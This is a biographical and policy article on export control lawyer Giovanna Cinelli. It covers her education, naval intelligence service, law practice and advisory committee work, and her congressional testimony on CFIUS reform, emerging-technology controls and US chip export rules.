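# Giovanna Cinelli: career and policy views of an export control lawyer

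## Who is Giovanna Cinelli, and what does an export control lawyer do?

Giovanna M. Cinelli is an American lawyer who specializes in export controls and the national security review of foreign investment. Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. Cinelli is a Deputy General Counsel at the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, where she oversees legal advice to a group of weapons programs called the Direct Report Portfolio Programs. Before she entered government in March 2025, she led the international trade and national security practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis.

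The Department of War Office of General Counsel listed her current post in a July 2026 roster of the department's senior lawyers and, in August, in her official biography, *Giovanna M. Cinelli*. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that she has since moved. Other biographies are out of date. In July, *Giovanna M. Cinelli* from George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), where she was a fellow, still listed her as a partner at Morgan Lewis. In June, the Federalist Society's *Giovanna M. Cinelli* gave her previous title, at the Department of Homeland Security, above a description of her old law practice.

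### Sending a sensor abroad

When a US firm wants to sell a foreign customer a sensor and the software that processes its readings, the firm's lawyer must determine which agency has jurisdiction, how that agency's rules classify the two items, and whether the sale requires a license. Cinelli (2024), in *Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field*, explained this process to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China Commission), which advises Congress.

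Which agency has jurisdiction over an item depends on the list it appears on. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and defense services, which are listed on the United States Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover dual-use items, meaning civil items that also have military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR, now under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have their own rules for nuclear goods and technology. If the sensor matches an entry on the Munitions List, the firm has to deal with the State Department, even if the customer is civilian. Some purely military items fall under Commerce because an earlier reform put them there. Cinelli's example was fasteners for stealth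 applications.

If the sensor falls under the EAR, the firm classifies it by comparing its function and technical specifications with the entries on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, the ECCN, and lists the reasons for control and the applicable licensing policies. The software is a separate item and needs its own classification.

If no entry on the control list describes an item that is subject to the EAR, the item belongs to a residual class, EAR99. This class includes safety pins, but also items a newcomer might expect to be tightly controlled. Cinelli listed a GPS-enabled "tactical" digital camera and a gesture recognition program that processes sensor data. The firm therefore cannot classify its software by how advanced it is or by a military-sounding name. It has to compare the software's technical features with the list, and do so again whenever the product or the list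 changes. It can also ask the government for a classification, but other firms may never learn the answer. Cinelli complained that the public has no consistent access to EAR99 classifications.

The firm usually needs no license for an EAR99 item, but this depends on the end user, the end use and the destination. For an item with an ECCN, it also depends on the reasons for control, such as national security or nonproliferation.

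The firm might be able to send its software to an ordinary customer in an allied country without a license, but it would need one for the same program if the customer were on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties under restrictions. Some entries restrict every item subject to the EAR, while others exclude EAR99 items. BIS also keeps a Denied Persons List and an Unverified List, and in December 2020 it started a separate list of military end users. Lawyers call checking a customer against these lists screening. The firm also has to look into the customer and the intended use for itself.

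If the sensor does need authorization, the firm can use a license exception or apply for an individual validated license. A license exception is a standing permission that requires no application, but the firm must satisfy every condition attached to it. With an individual validated license, the firm must wait for BIS to decide before it ships. BIS chairs a review in which the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can give their views. The review starts from a presumption of approval or denial, but neither guarantees the outcome. BIS can refuse a sale to an ally on national security grounds, and it sometimes approves a sale to a company on the Entity List, for a shorter period or on condition that the parties report how the customer is using the item. It may also return the application without action because the firm needs no license or because BIS has no jurisdiction over the item.

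The firm's obligations continue after the first shipment. The EAR cover reexport, when the customer sends the sensor to a third country, and retransfer, when the customer passes it to someone else in the same country. They also cover the release of technology to foreign persons wherever those persons are, so the firm may need a license before it shows a foreign engineer in its US office how to build the sensor.

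A wrong classification undermines every later decision. Cinelli compared it to the "fruit of the poisonous tree", the doctrine under which American courts exclude evidence derived from an illegal search. If the firm treats the sensor as EAR99 when an ECCN describes it, it may skip a license it needs. If the sensor belongs on the Munitions List, a license from BIS comes from the wrong agency. According to Cinelli, the two most common mistakes in BIS civil enforcement cases are misclassification and failure to identify a sanctioned party. Over the 15 years before her testimony, those cases included exports of EAR99 items to sanctioned parties, so a firm can break the law by exporting a product that rarely needs a license. A misrepresentation or material omission in a license application can itself be a violation.

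Some errors are hard to avoid because information about a foreign company may not be available in its home country, and the US government may withhold what it knows to protect intelligence gathering. Cinelli made this argument while in private practice, and exporters would benefit if the government told them more. But she could point to the Energy Department, which had the same difficulty. When industry asked the department in a rulemaking for a list of senior foreign officials, it said that a complete list would be hard to compile and that it lacked the resources to do this for every company in the battery supply chain.

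A firm that discovers a violation has to decide whether to report it. In memoranda from 2023 and 2024, Matthew Axelrod, then in charge of export enforcement at BIS, distinguished how BIS would handle "technical" and serious violations and explained when it would count a failure to disclose against a firm. He also wrote that companies and universities must have compliance programs. Cinelli noted that neither ECRA nor the EAR requires one, so lawyers have to advise clients on an expectation with no clear basis in the text of the law. Investigations and settlements are also a large part of an export control lawyer's work. In its last biography of Cinelli before she entered government, Morgan Lewis listed civil and criminal export investigations as part of her practice.

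### Buying the company that makes the sensor

Now suppose the foreign customer offers to buy the whole firm. The buyer would control the firm's engineers and designs, and could decide what it makes next and for whom. A license to export one model of sensor does not cover this transfer of control.

Deals of this kind go to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. FindKnowDo's *House Subcommittee Examines CFIUS, New Bipartisan Legislation Would Expand Authority* describes its powers before Congress changed the law in 2018. CFIUS reviewed mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could result in foreign control of a US business, and it could recommend that the President block a deal. Its review therefore starts with the buyer and the business, whereas export licensing starts with the item.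 CFIUS can also clear a deal subject to mitigation, meaning conditions that reduce the risk. In the sensor case, the new owner might have to accept limits on its access to certain designs.

A test of foreign control misses investors who take a smaller stake but still have a say in the business or can see its technology. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) widened the powers of CFIUS. Vote Smart's *Subcommittee Examines Proposed CFIUS Legislation* (2018), a House subcommittee's press release, summarizes the original bill, which would have extended those powers to non-passive investments, purchases and leases of real estate, and certain outbound transactions. The outbound provision came close to export controls, since a US firm can transfer technology through a joint venture abroad as well as through a sale.

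CFIUS approval does not replace an export license. If the sale goes through and the new owner wants the sensor's design files at its headquarters overseas, the firm is again sending technology to a foreign person. It has to classify the files and check whether it needs a license, just as it did for the sensor. This is one reason lawyers such as Cinelli handle both CFIUS reviews and export licensing.

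### Education and clerkships

Cinelli earned a BA from Loyola University (a name several American universities share) in 1981, an MA from the College of William and Mary in 1982, and a law degree, a JD, from the Catholic University of America in Washington in 1986. The dates come from Chambers' *Giovanna M Cinelli* (2023), an entry in a guide that ranks lawyers, for which she supplied the details herself.

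The subject of her master's degree is uncertain without a record from the college. Chambers lists "Industrial Relations", the study of employers and labor. Three other biographies list International Relations: *Giovanna M. Cinelli*, from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a 2021 hearing; the version the commission published in 2024; and *Giovanna Cinelli*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank where she was a senior fellow. International relations would fit her later career better, and someone could easily have confused two such similar phrases. However, the three biographies share much of their wording and probably go back to one original, so they count for less than three separate confirmations.

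In law school, Cinelli edited a journal in a field far from arms and trade. She recalls in *Volume II* (Cinelli, 1994) that she was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Contemporary Health Law and Policy* from the spring of 1985 until she graduated in May 1986. The journal was new and its future was in doubt. Smith (1994), the professor who founded it, writes in the history *In the Beginning* that the law faculty approved it provisionally in the fall of 1984 and fully only in the spring of 1986. The faculty editors chose the student editor-in-chief, while at the school's older law review the student board made that choice.

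Cinelli's work in that post was largely administrative. She saw the first issue through publication, and she and her staff painted and furnished run-down rooms as an office. They also had to decide how the journal would select its members. The law school hesitated to pay for an unproven publication, so her executive editor sold subscriptions until the journal met the school's target. The second issue came out slightly late, as her board was graduating. Her essay is a warm tribute for the journal's tenth anniversary, but Smith's history supports the main facts. When she wrote it, she was a senior associate at the firm Hale and Dorr.

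Cinelli also clerked for two judges. A law clerk does research and drafting for a judge, usually for a year or two soon after law school. The Department of War Office of General Counsel names the judges as Steffen W. Graae of the District of Columbia Superior Court, the city's local trial court, and "Philip J. Nichols" of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in customs, patent and government contract cases, among others. The second judge was actually Philip Nichols Jr., whose career appears in the Federal Judicial Center's *Nichols, Philip, Jr*. Nichols had firsthand experience of trade administration, having been commissioner of customs in the early 1960s and then a judge of the US Customs Court.

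The dates of Cinelli's two clerkships are not on public record. Nichols took senior status, a form of semi-retirement, in October 1983 and died in January 1990, so if Cinelli clerked for him after law school, she did so between mid-1986 and January 1990. Law360's *Q&A With Jones Day's Giovanna Cinelli* (2013) credited her in March 2013 with more than 24 years in export and national security work, which suggests that she was in the field by early 1989. In her 2024 testimony, she counted 37 years as a national security lawyer, or since about 1987. These round figures may include her time as a clerk, and they do not show which clerkship came first.

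### Naval intelligence

Alongside her legal career, Cinelli served as an intelligence officer in the US Naval Reserve, the Navy's part-time force. She specialized in Soviet-designed submarines and, according to CEPA, "defense industrial base issues", which concern the companies and shipyards that build and supply a country's weapons. These short descriptions don't make clear whether she studied the Soviet industrial base, the American one or both. Her rank and years of service are not public either. Morgan Lewis (2017) described the service in the past tense when it announced her hiring that May, and in April 2018 it called her a former "special duty intelligence officer", the Navy's term for an officer who specializes in intelligence.

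The two careers had subject matter in common. An analyst of foreign submarines wants to know what another country can build and which parts or skills it lacks, and export controls exist partly to keep it from getting them. Cinelli told the China Commission in 2024 that her reserve duty had informed her views on the subject. In 2013, well into her legal career, she earned an executive education certificate in national and international security from Harvard's Kennedy School of Government.

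## What did she do in private practice, on advisory committees and at George Mason?

Cinelli worked for at least four law firms before she entered government. The earliest on record is Hale and Dorr, where she worked in 1994. Public sources do not show where she worked over the next fifteen years, but by October 2009 she chaired the export control practice at Patton Boggs. According to Law360's *Q&A With Patton Boggs' Giovanna Cinelli* (2009), her clients came from the satellite, fighter aircraft, encryption and software industries, among others, and she advised on industrial espionage as well as licensing. By March 2013 she was a partner in Jones Day's Washington office, and Law360 also listed missiles and submarines among the industries she had advised.

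She moved to Morgan Lewis on May 1, 2017, with Kenneth Nunnenkamp, a trade lawyer who had served in the Marine Corps and as a military lawyer. Morgan Lewis (2017) said only that they came from "another global law firm", where Cinelli had led the export controls and national security practice. That may have been Jones Day, but the evidence is a profile from 2013, four years before the move. She joined as co-leader of the trade practice. The firm introduced Nunnenkamp as a partner and did not name the other co-leader. By March 2018, Morgan Lewis' *International Trade Partners Reappointed to Regional Export Advisory Councils* (2018) was calling her simply the practice's leader, a position she kept until she left.

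### Investigations, deals and expert testimony

Much of her work began when a company suspected that it had broken the rules. For example, a sensor maker might find that its engineers have been emailing controlled design files to a supplier abroad. Its lawyers plan an investigation, collect the emails, interview the engineers and work out which files needed a license. The company can then report its own violation, which is called a voluntary disclosure, in the hope of a lighter penalty. If an agency has already heard about the problem, it may order the company to explain, and lawyers call the reply a directed disclosure. When Morgan Lewis hired the pair, it said that Nunnenkamp managed this process from the plan to the final resolution. It also said that some of Cinelli's investigations were classified and that she negotiated settlements with the government.

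It is unclear how many investigations she handled. Morgan Lewis put the number in the "dozens" in its last biography of her. Her 2022 speaker biography for the South by Southwest festival gave the number as "hundreds", and also listed due diligence for hundreds of investments. Neither source lists the cases, so the lower figure is safer.

Due diligence is the check a buyer makes before it acquires a company. A buyer can inherit responsibility for old export violations, so its lawyers look at how the target classified its products, which licenses it held and where it shipped. They may find a problem that lowers the price or that the parties have to disclose before closing. If the buyer is foreign, the deal may also need CFIUS clearance, and Cinelli advised clients on the mitigation terms. The practice also had clients outside the defense industry. Legal 500's *Morgan, Lewis & Bockius LLP*,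 an undated guide entry that names her as practice head, mentions companies in life sciences, investment management and technology. The team also helped individuals seek removal from the Treasury Department's sanctions lists.

Cinelli also testified as an expert witness in lawsuits and arbitrations, in the United States and abroad. Export controls can obstruct a trial because each side must normally give the other its relevant documents. If those documents contain controlled technical data and someone on the other side is a foreign person, handing them over may require a license. A foreign court may also order a company to produce material that American law forbids it to send. Cinelli testified on how the ITAR and EAR apply in such disputes. She later led panel discussions with bankruptcy and district court judges on how technology can leak through court proceedings.

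Her public biographies do not name clients or cases, as is to be expected in confidential work. Other lawyers rated her well. Chambers placed her in the third band of its 2023 US ranking for export controls and sanctions, and Morgan Lewis (2019) reported that Global Investigations Review had named her one of Washington's 25 most respected sanctions lawyers.

### Consent agreements

Morgan Lewis credits Cinelli with negotiating six consent agreements with the State Department. A consent agreement settles civil charges that a company violated the ITAR. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which administers those rules, sets out the alleged violations in a proposed charging letter. The company can fight the charges before an administrative law judge, but most prefer to negotiate.

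A company that settles normally pays a civil penalty, part of which the department may let it spend on improving its own compliance. It also accepts supervision, often for about three years. It typically has to appoint a special compliance officer who reports to the department, pay for outside audits, and tighten its training and record keeping. The negotiators therefore have to settle how closely the government will watch the company as well as the size of the penalty.

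A company can get into this position without shipping a weapon, as one well-known settlement shows. In the 1990s, Chinese rockets carrying American-made satellites failed several times. Launch insurers wanted to know why, and the satellite makers investigated and shared technical information with Chinese engineers. Under the ITAR, helping a foreign party with rocket technology is a defense service, which requires authorization even if no hardware is exported. Loral, one of the satellite makers, agreed in January 2002 to pay $14 million. According to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Loral Agrees to a $14 Million Settlement for Alleged ITAR Violations* (2002), the settlement came six years after Loral disclosed the matter, and Loral's share price fell 5 percent on the news. There is no sign that Cinelli worked on the case.

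The State Department publishes its consent agreements, so the six companies Cinelli represented are probably on public record, but Morgan Lewis does not name them or give dates. The longer biography from the National Security Institute repeats the firm's sentence almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm that account.

Other exporters read these agreements to learn how the department interprets its rules. Cinelli used them this way in April 2006, when she quoted from a Boeing consent agreement at a meeting of State Department officials and industry representatives. The agreement was less than four weeks old.

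### Advisory committees

The occasion was a meeting of the Defense Trade Advisory Group (DTAG), which advises the State Department on arms exports. Federal advisory committees bring in outsiders to comment on policy. They hold public meetings and have no power to make decisions, according to *New Leaders Named to Advisory Panel on Women's Service*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine report on a Pentagon committee. DTAG's members include lawyers, consultants and people from defense companies, trade associations, universities and foundations. An assistant secretary of state appoints them for renewable two-year terms, and they may have to pay for their own travel.

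According to Morgan Lewis, Cinelli served on the Defense Trade Advisory Group (DTAG) from 1992 to 2008, the last two years as vice chair, and again from 2014. The China Commission described her in 2024 as a member "since 1992", which omits the gap, but *DTAG Committee Members 2012-2014 Term*, the group's official roster, does not list her. When the State Department reappointed her for 2020 to 2022, Morgan Lewis (2020) called her the group's longest-serving member. Her committee work continued until she joined the Department of Homeland Security in March 2025, according to the Department of War Office of General Counsel.

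She sat on the Commerce Department's Regulations and Procedures Technical Advisory Committee, which advises BIS on the EAR and its licensing procedures. According to most sources, she served for eight years, ending as vice chair. Morgan Lewis lists her as a member from 1992 to 1999 and vice chair from 1999 to 2001, which is closer to nine years.

She joined the Virginia/DC District Export Council in 2011. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the members of these regional councils, but much of their advice goes to small and medium-sized local businesses that want to export. Members also promote trade and lobby for policies they favor. Her third term ran to December 2020. In early 2025, Morgan Lewis still described her as serving that term, so its description was probably out of date, though the firm also listed her membership as current.

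The Department of War also says she served on a Defense Department advisory committee, but doesn't name it. Morgan Lewis lists three federal advisory bodies, DTAG and the two at Commerce, and none at Defense. The Department of War may have mistaken one of the Commerce bodies for a Defense committee, or her firm may have left a committee out. Without a membership roster, the Defense appointment remains unconfirmed.

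### What she did on DTAG

The Defense Trade Advisory Group's *Minutes of the April 21, 2006, Plenary Session* (2006) give the clearest account of Cinelli's committee work. She chaired a working group on commodity jurisdiction, the procedure by which an exporter asks the State Department whether an item falls under the ITAR. A sensor maker that cannot tell whether to apply to State or Commerce would start with this procedure.

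Her group found the department's decisions slow, inconsistent and hard for outsiders to follow. It also found that the technical standards behind them did not match current technology. Exporters caused some of the delay, because their submissions varied in quality and the department often had to ask for more information.

The group objected that a new electronic form suited hardware but not technical data or services, for which a question about ten years of sales history made little sense. It also said the form did not work well for people applying anonymously or on another party's behalf, and took longer to fill in than the official estimate of two hours. The group wanted electronic filing of these requests to stay optional. At the same meeting, officials announced plans to require electronic filing for license applications, because electronic applications took half as long to review as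 paper ones.

The Boeing agreement mattered to Cinelli's presentation because in it the department took the position that this procedure was the only official way to resolve a question of jurisdiction. She also quoted a draft charging letter against Goodrich and L-3 Communications, in which the department treated a jurisdiction request as an export document. On that reading, a company can face charges solely for making a false statement in its request. Exporters thus had to rely on a procedure that her group considered unpredictable, and they risked a penalty if they used it carelessly.

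Cinelli also belonged to a 17-member working group on brokers, the intermediaries who help arrange arms sales. The department had begun to look harder for brokers who lacked its approval. The group proposed exempting international sales representatives from broker registration and licensing when they worked on arms transfers the government had already authorized. It argued that registration could make American companies lose foreign contracts and could disrupt existing programs. The department's compliance director replied that the rules had not changed and that officials were enforcing them more closely.

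### Advice from the regulated

Cinelli and her colleagues had a conflict of interest because they were advising the State Department on rules that bound their own clients and employers. The brokering proposal, for example, would have spared those companies paperwork and scrutiny.

The department knows this and accounts for it in the terms of membership. In Federal Register's *Defense Trade Advisory Group; Notice of Membership* (2018), it asks members for candid advice but also expects them to represent their organizations' views. Members are to base recommendations on US national security and foreign policy interests and on the interests of the entities they represent. The notice gives no rule for choosing between these interests when they diverge, other than a reminder that arms transfers must serve national interests.

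The case for the arrangement is that officials need to know how their rules work in practice. In 2006 the department was receiving about 65,000 license applications a year, after three years of 8 percent annual growth with no additional staff. Officials sent back a fifth of the applications without action. A confusing form adds to that load, and the people who fill it in can spot the problem sooner than those who designed it. The department still relies on such help. ExecutiveGov's *State Department Opens Applications for Defense Trade Advisory Group* credits DTAG with supporting recent efforts to reduce reporting burdens and develop compliance guidelines.

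The argument against the group is that the department hears mostly from one side. The 2012–2014 roster has 43 members, including employees of Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, as well as lawyers, consultants and university compliance staff, but nobody from an arms control or human rights organization. Those organizations can attend the public meetings but do not sit on the working groups that draft the proposals.

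By the time of the 2006 meeting, the Federal Advisory Committee Act had forced the brokering group to suspend its talks with officials, and the department could reject anything the group proposed. These limits make it harder for members to influence policy in secret, but they do not make the membership more balanced. Cinelli's work on commodity jurisdiction is easier to defend than the brokering proposal because clearer and faster decisions would have helped the government as well as exporters.

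### George Mason and other affiliations

The National Security Institute opened in 2017 at George Mason University's law school. It has its own policy agenda, and National Security Institute (2021) describes the institute's purpose as supporting a "robust American national security posture". It relies on volunteer experts, many of them former officials, who write papers, brief congressional staff and testify. Cinelli was one of these experts when she appeared before the China Commission in 2021 and 2024.

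National Security Institute (2018), a September announcement of new visiting fellows, does not include her. Morgan Lewis lists her as a visiting fellow at the institute from 2019 to 2021 and as a fellow in 2022. The institute promotes some visiting fellows to fellow, which may explain the change. Its 2020–2021 report also lists her as an adjunct professor of law, a part-time teaching post, so the sources that call her a faculty member are describing a second role. The institute did not use the titles consistently, and its list *Giovanna Cinelli In The News* still called her a visiting fellow in July 2024. That list is a poor guide to her writing because it credits her with a Penn State notice about a commencement speaker.

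NSI has not announced an end to the fellowship, but its outdated profile of Cinelli is weak evidence that she remains a fellow.

Cinelli had shorter or less documented ties to other organizations. She was a senior fellow in CEPA's technology policy program, but CEPA gives no dates. In 2019 she joined the board of advisors of a cyber and technology center at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Between 2019 and 2021 she gave her views on foreign investment screening to European Union offices and Japan's economy ministry, according to her South by Southwest biography. Her most senior role outside the law was chair of Women in Aerospace, an association that promotes women's careers in the industry. She joined in 2010 and chaired it in 2015, the first lawyer and first non-engineer in the role.

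## What has she argued about foreign investment, chip controls and AI?

Cinelli set out her policy views in testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2018 and to the China Commission in September 2021 and May 2024. Each time she said she spoke for herself, not for her firm or its clients. In the first two testimonies she argued that the government saw too little of the technology that foreigners were acquiring, and that it changed the law only after something had gone wrong. By 2024 BIS had acted quickly against China's chip industry, and she objected that its haste had hurt exporters.

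### Support for FIRRMA

In April 2018, CFIUS could still review only deals that brought foreign control, and companies filed voluntarily. In the hearing record, *H.R. 4311, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2017* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2018), Cinelli's oral and written statements support the bill that became FIRRMA. She told the members that, by some calculations, companies carried out 20,000 to 40,000 cross-border activities a year that transferred technology in some form, and that CFIUS saw a tiny fraction of them. She gave no source for the figure, and it does not show how many of the transfers did harm.

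Her written statement gave more detail on how deals escaped review. A foreign company that could not get a technology through an export license could buy into the firm that owned it. The parties could then adjust the buyer's share, its board seats or the timing of asset transfers until they saw little reason to file. A buyer could also get technology from a bankrupt firm or through a joint venture in which no "US business" changed hands. CFIUS reviewed one deal at a time, so it could miss a buyer gaining control of a supply chain through a series of purchases. Its forms had no question about a buyer's earlier unreported deals in the same industry. Cinelli said she had advised on hundreds of cross-border transactions. She also said she had spent 15 years as a naval intelligence officer, but did not give dates.

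Clay Lowery, who had worked on the previous CFIUS rules as a Treasury official, used her figure to argue against the bill, asking how many of those yearly transfers the committee would now have to review. His main objection was to the provision on outbound transactions. An American company could send technology abroad under a contract without going to CFIUS, but might need a review to send the same technology to a joint venture. Lowery thought export controls were the right tool for such cases. Michael Brown, who had studied Chinese investment in American start-ups for the Defense Department, replied that in practice export controls did not cover emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

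Representative Denny Heck, a sponsor of the bill, asked Cinelli what she meant by a loss of visibility. She said that even when a technology is on the control list, a company may be able to send it abroad under a license exception without telling the government. She counted at least 18 such exceptions at Commerce. Officials therefore had to decide what to control next without knowing which technologies had already gone abroad. She suggested preventing too many filings by building on a clause in the bill that exempted transactions if other laws could deal with them.

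Representative Trey Hollingsworth answered that the exceptions existed for good reason, and that companies should not have to write to the government every time they did business across a border. A license exception reflects an official judgment that a type of transfer needs no individual review, so Cinelli's argument about visibility better supports a duty to report such transfers than sending more of them to CFIUS.

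She also disagreed with the investors about delay. David Marchick of the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, said that one missing signature had added 30 days to a harmless deal. Cinelli replied that parties who knew the holdup was administrative would close anyway. Marchick said his firm preferred to wait for clearance, and Hollingsworth, who had bought and sold companies himself, doubted that buyers could be persuaded so easily to do so without it.

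Representative Brad Sherman asked her why the law should not treat every Chinese company as an arm of the Chinese government. She said that Americans might be imposing their own idea of corporate law on China, which does not separate state-owned enterprises from other companies in the same way. Sherman took this as support for his position, but she did not endorse a blanket rule, and in her written statement she praised the bill for containing no general presumption against any country.

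Congress passed FIRRMA that August. The law extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to some minority investments and made some filings mandatory for the first time. Congress dropped the outbound provision and left those transfers to export controls, as Lowery had wanted. More filings meant more work for lawyers like Cinelli, and Hollingsworth had warned about the legal fees. But Cinelli had asked CFIUS to publish more about the deals it cleared, so that companies would know when they didn't need to file.

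### Emerging technologies

In *Assessing Export Controls and Foreign Investment Review* (2021), Cinelli asked Congress to separate FIRRMA from ECRA. FIRRMA's list of critical technologies includes emerging and foundational technologies, which ECRA tells the government to identify and control because they are essential to national security. Until officials have done so, a foreigner investing in a company that makes one may have no duty to file.

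She argued that export controls and investment reviews had always been reactive. Congress gave CFIUS a statutory basis in 1988, after Japanese investors bought American semiconductor companies. It revised the law in 2007 after a Dubai company's deal to manage US ports, and again in 2018 after Chinese investment in the chip industry.

To show how little the government saw of exports, she counted the classifications that the State Department published between 2010 and 2020. About 84 percent of the items fell under Commerce, and about 26 percent of those, or roughly 22 percent of the total, were EAR99. The EAR99 items included software for tracking drones and aircraft, a tablet for a portable system that neutralizes chemical agents, and a master's thesis on rocket avionics. Such items rarely need a license, so the government may never hear of their export.

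The count does not show that officials classified these items wrongly or that any of the exports did harm. It covers only the items that exporters chose to submit to State. Cinelli thought the true share of EAR99 items was probably higher, since companies classify thousands of products themselves. One of her examples was a plate of nearly pure tantalum, a metal that the government lists as a critical mineral. She saw a conflict between that listing and the plate's export classification, but the list is about whether the United States can get enough tantalum, while the classification is about what a foreign buyer could do with it.

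Cinelli had four objections to the link with ECRA, including that its process had no published timetable and no procedure for urgent cases. She also objected that it steered technologies toward the EAR when some might belong with the State Department, the Energy Department or even the Food and Drug Administration.

Another objection was that the EAR generally follow lists that governments negotiate in groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. These negotiations take time. In December 2019 the members agreed to control six emerging technologies, and Commerce added them to its list in October 2020. In the almost ten months between, a foreign investor could buy into a company that made one of them without triggering the rules on critical technologies.

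The delay began after the negotiations had ended, so it is evidence of slow rulemaking in Washington. Separating FIRRMA from ECRA would help only if other agencies worked faster. Commerce also had a temporary classification, 0Y521, that it could use while negotiations continued. Cinelli acknowledged this in a footnote and asked how many technologies the department had classified that way.

Her strongest objection was that exporting a product carries different risks from selling the company that makes it. Officials might reasonably let a foreign customer buy a sensor but not let it buy the sensor's maker, so a list drawn up for exports is a poor guide to which acquisitions need review.

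Finally, she pointed out that other agencies already had the power to identify critical technologies. In 2018, Congress had authorized the Defense Department to keep its own list, and she feared that the link to ECRA would limit the list's use in CFIUS reviews.

If Congress would not separate the laws, she wanted it to let other CFIUS members designate technologies themselves. She also backed Senator Tom Cotton's proposal to make the Defense Department permanent deputy chair of CFIUS. The Treasury Department chairs the committee and decides which agencies may help lead a review, but Cinelli wanted the agencies to decide for themselves. By the end of 2025, Congress had not separated the laws or adopted Cotton's proposal.

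Cinelli went further in an appendix to her testimony. She asked, only as a question for study, whether the government should treat emerging technologies like certain nuclear data, which are "born restricted" under the Atomic Energy Act until officials release them. If this rule applied to a field such as AI, researchers would need permission to share new work abroad before anyone had shown that the work was dangerous.

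Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, sat on the same panel and wanted Congress to keep ECRA's process, fund it properly and be patient. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2021) warned that controls imposed by the United States alone usually backfire. He said customers turn to foreign suppliers, who spend the extra income on research and overtake their American competitors, while the target country still gets the technology. His priority was to persuade the few allies that make the same technologies to adopt the same controls.

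This is a strong argument against unilateral export controls but a weaker one against Cinelli's proposal. If CFIUS put a technology on a separate list for investment reviews, American companies could still sell it abroad, so they would not have to give up customers to a foreign competitor, though they might lose some foreign investors.

The two witnesses also disagreed about whether to define "national security". Cinelli liked that the term was vague because this let the government adapt. Wolf wanted the administration to define it for controls aimed at China. He argued that officials cannot decide what to control until they know what they are trying to prevent. To control missiles, for example, experts work out which parts and software a missile requires. Wolf was more convincing, because if several agencies could each designate technologies under an undefined term, companies would have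 to guess which technologies would be designated next. Cinelli said in the same testimony that agencies should reveal the standards behind their decisions.

### The chip rules

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and certain supercomputers. Officials said that China was removing the barriers between its civilian and military industries and could use such chips for military purposes. BIS created new classifications and license requirements, and limited the help Americans could give to advanced chip production in China. It also expected exporters to find out what kind of work a Chinese plant was doing. It had consulted Japan and the Netherlands, which make important chip equipment, but went ahead before they were ready.

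In her 2024 testimony, Cinelli used these rules as a case study of rushed regulation. Companies told BIS that the 2022 rule was vague and hard to apply. In October 2023 BIS issued a revised rule, which folded the new classifications into existing ones, dropped some of them, clarified the limits on American support and added license requirements. Companies still had complaints, and in April 2024 BIS published a third rule to correct the first two. It changed technical thresholds again and restored controls on items that the earlier rules had left out, so an exporter could have shipped a product lawfully in March and needed a license for it in April.

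Peter Harrell, who had worked in the Biden White House, told the same panel that repeated revision was "a strength, not a weakness". Harrell (2024), in *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell*, argued that the government should start with fairly narrow controls and expand them as it finds gaps, because broad controls on an economy the size of China's could have serious unintended effects. He also defended acting before the allies, some of whom will not act until the United States does. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own equipment controls in 2023, but these did not go as far. Japanese and Dutch citizens, for example, could still service some equipment already in China that American citizens no longer could.

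Harrell's best evidence for acting quickly was that Chinese companies stockpiled when governments gave notice. Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy equipment in the months before the Japanese and Dutch controls took effect, and Huawei stockpiled Western chips before American restrictions in 2020. If BIS had published its 2022 rule as a draft and waited for comments, Chinese buyers would probably have done the same.

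Some of the later changes fit Harrell's account. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had designed products for China that fell just under the 2022 limits, and BIS could hardly have closed that gap before it appeared. But reorganizing the classifications and restoring omitted items look more like fixes for poor drafting. Haste is a better excuse for mistakes in the first rule than for those that remained after the second, which BIS issued a year later, after receiving public comments.

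Cinelli accepted that the government had understandable reasons to move fast, and her criticism is fair about the drafting. But it is in tension with her 2021 testimony, in which she complained that technologies went uncontrolled while governments negotiated. In 2022 BIS acted without waiting for an agreement, and that choice caused some of the problems she described. She wanted rules that anticipated threats, but did not explain how officials could write them before they knew which products companies would design.

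In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Wolf (2024) said that BIS lacked the resources to evaluate properly whether most of its controls worked. He asked Congress to fund an office at Commerce to study this, and Harrell proposed a similar unit for economic analysis. Cinelli's case study also lacks such an evaluation, since it describes the burden on exporters without measuring it or comparing it with the effect on China.

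### Shared lists and a definition of AI

Cinelli's 2024 proposals were mostly meant to make the rules easier to follow. She asked Congress to authorize a single control list for all agencies. The Obama administration set the same goal in 2010 but never reached it. The agencies' current lists are based on different statutes and have different licensing policies, so merging them would take more than copying them into one document. Congress had not merged them by the end of 2025.

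She also wanted one list of sanctioned parties. The government already offers a combined search tool, the Consolidated Screening List, but each list in it has its own legal effects, so an exporter who finds a match still has to work out which restrictions apply.

Finding a listed company's subsidiaries is harder, and Cinelli asked the government to share more of what it knew about affiliates and about companies half owned by sanctioned parties. In September 2025, BIS instead extended its restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, even if the companies weren't listed themselves, which left exporters to trace ownership on their own. In November 2025, after a trade truce with China, BIS suspended the rule until November 9, 2026.

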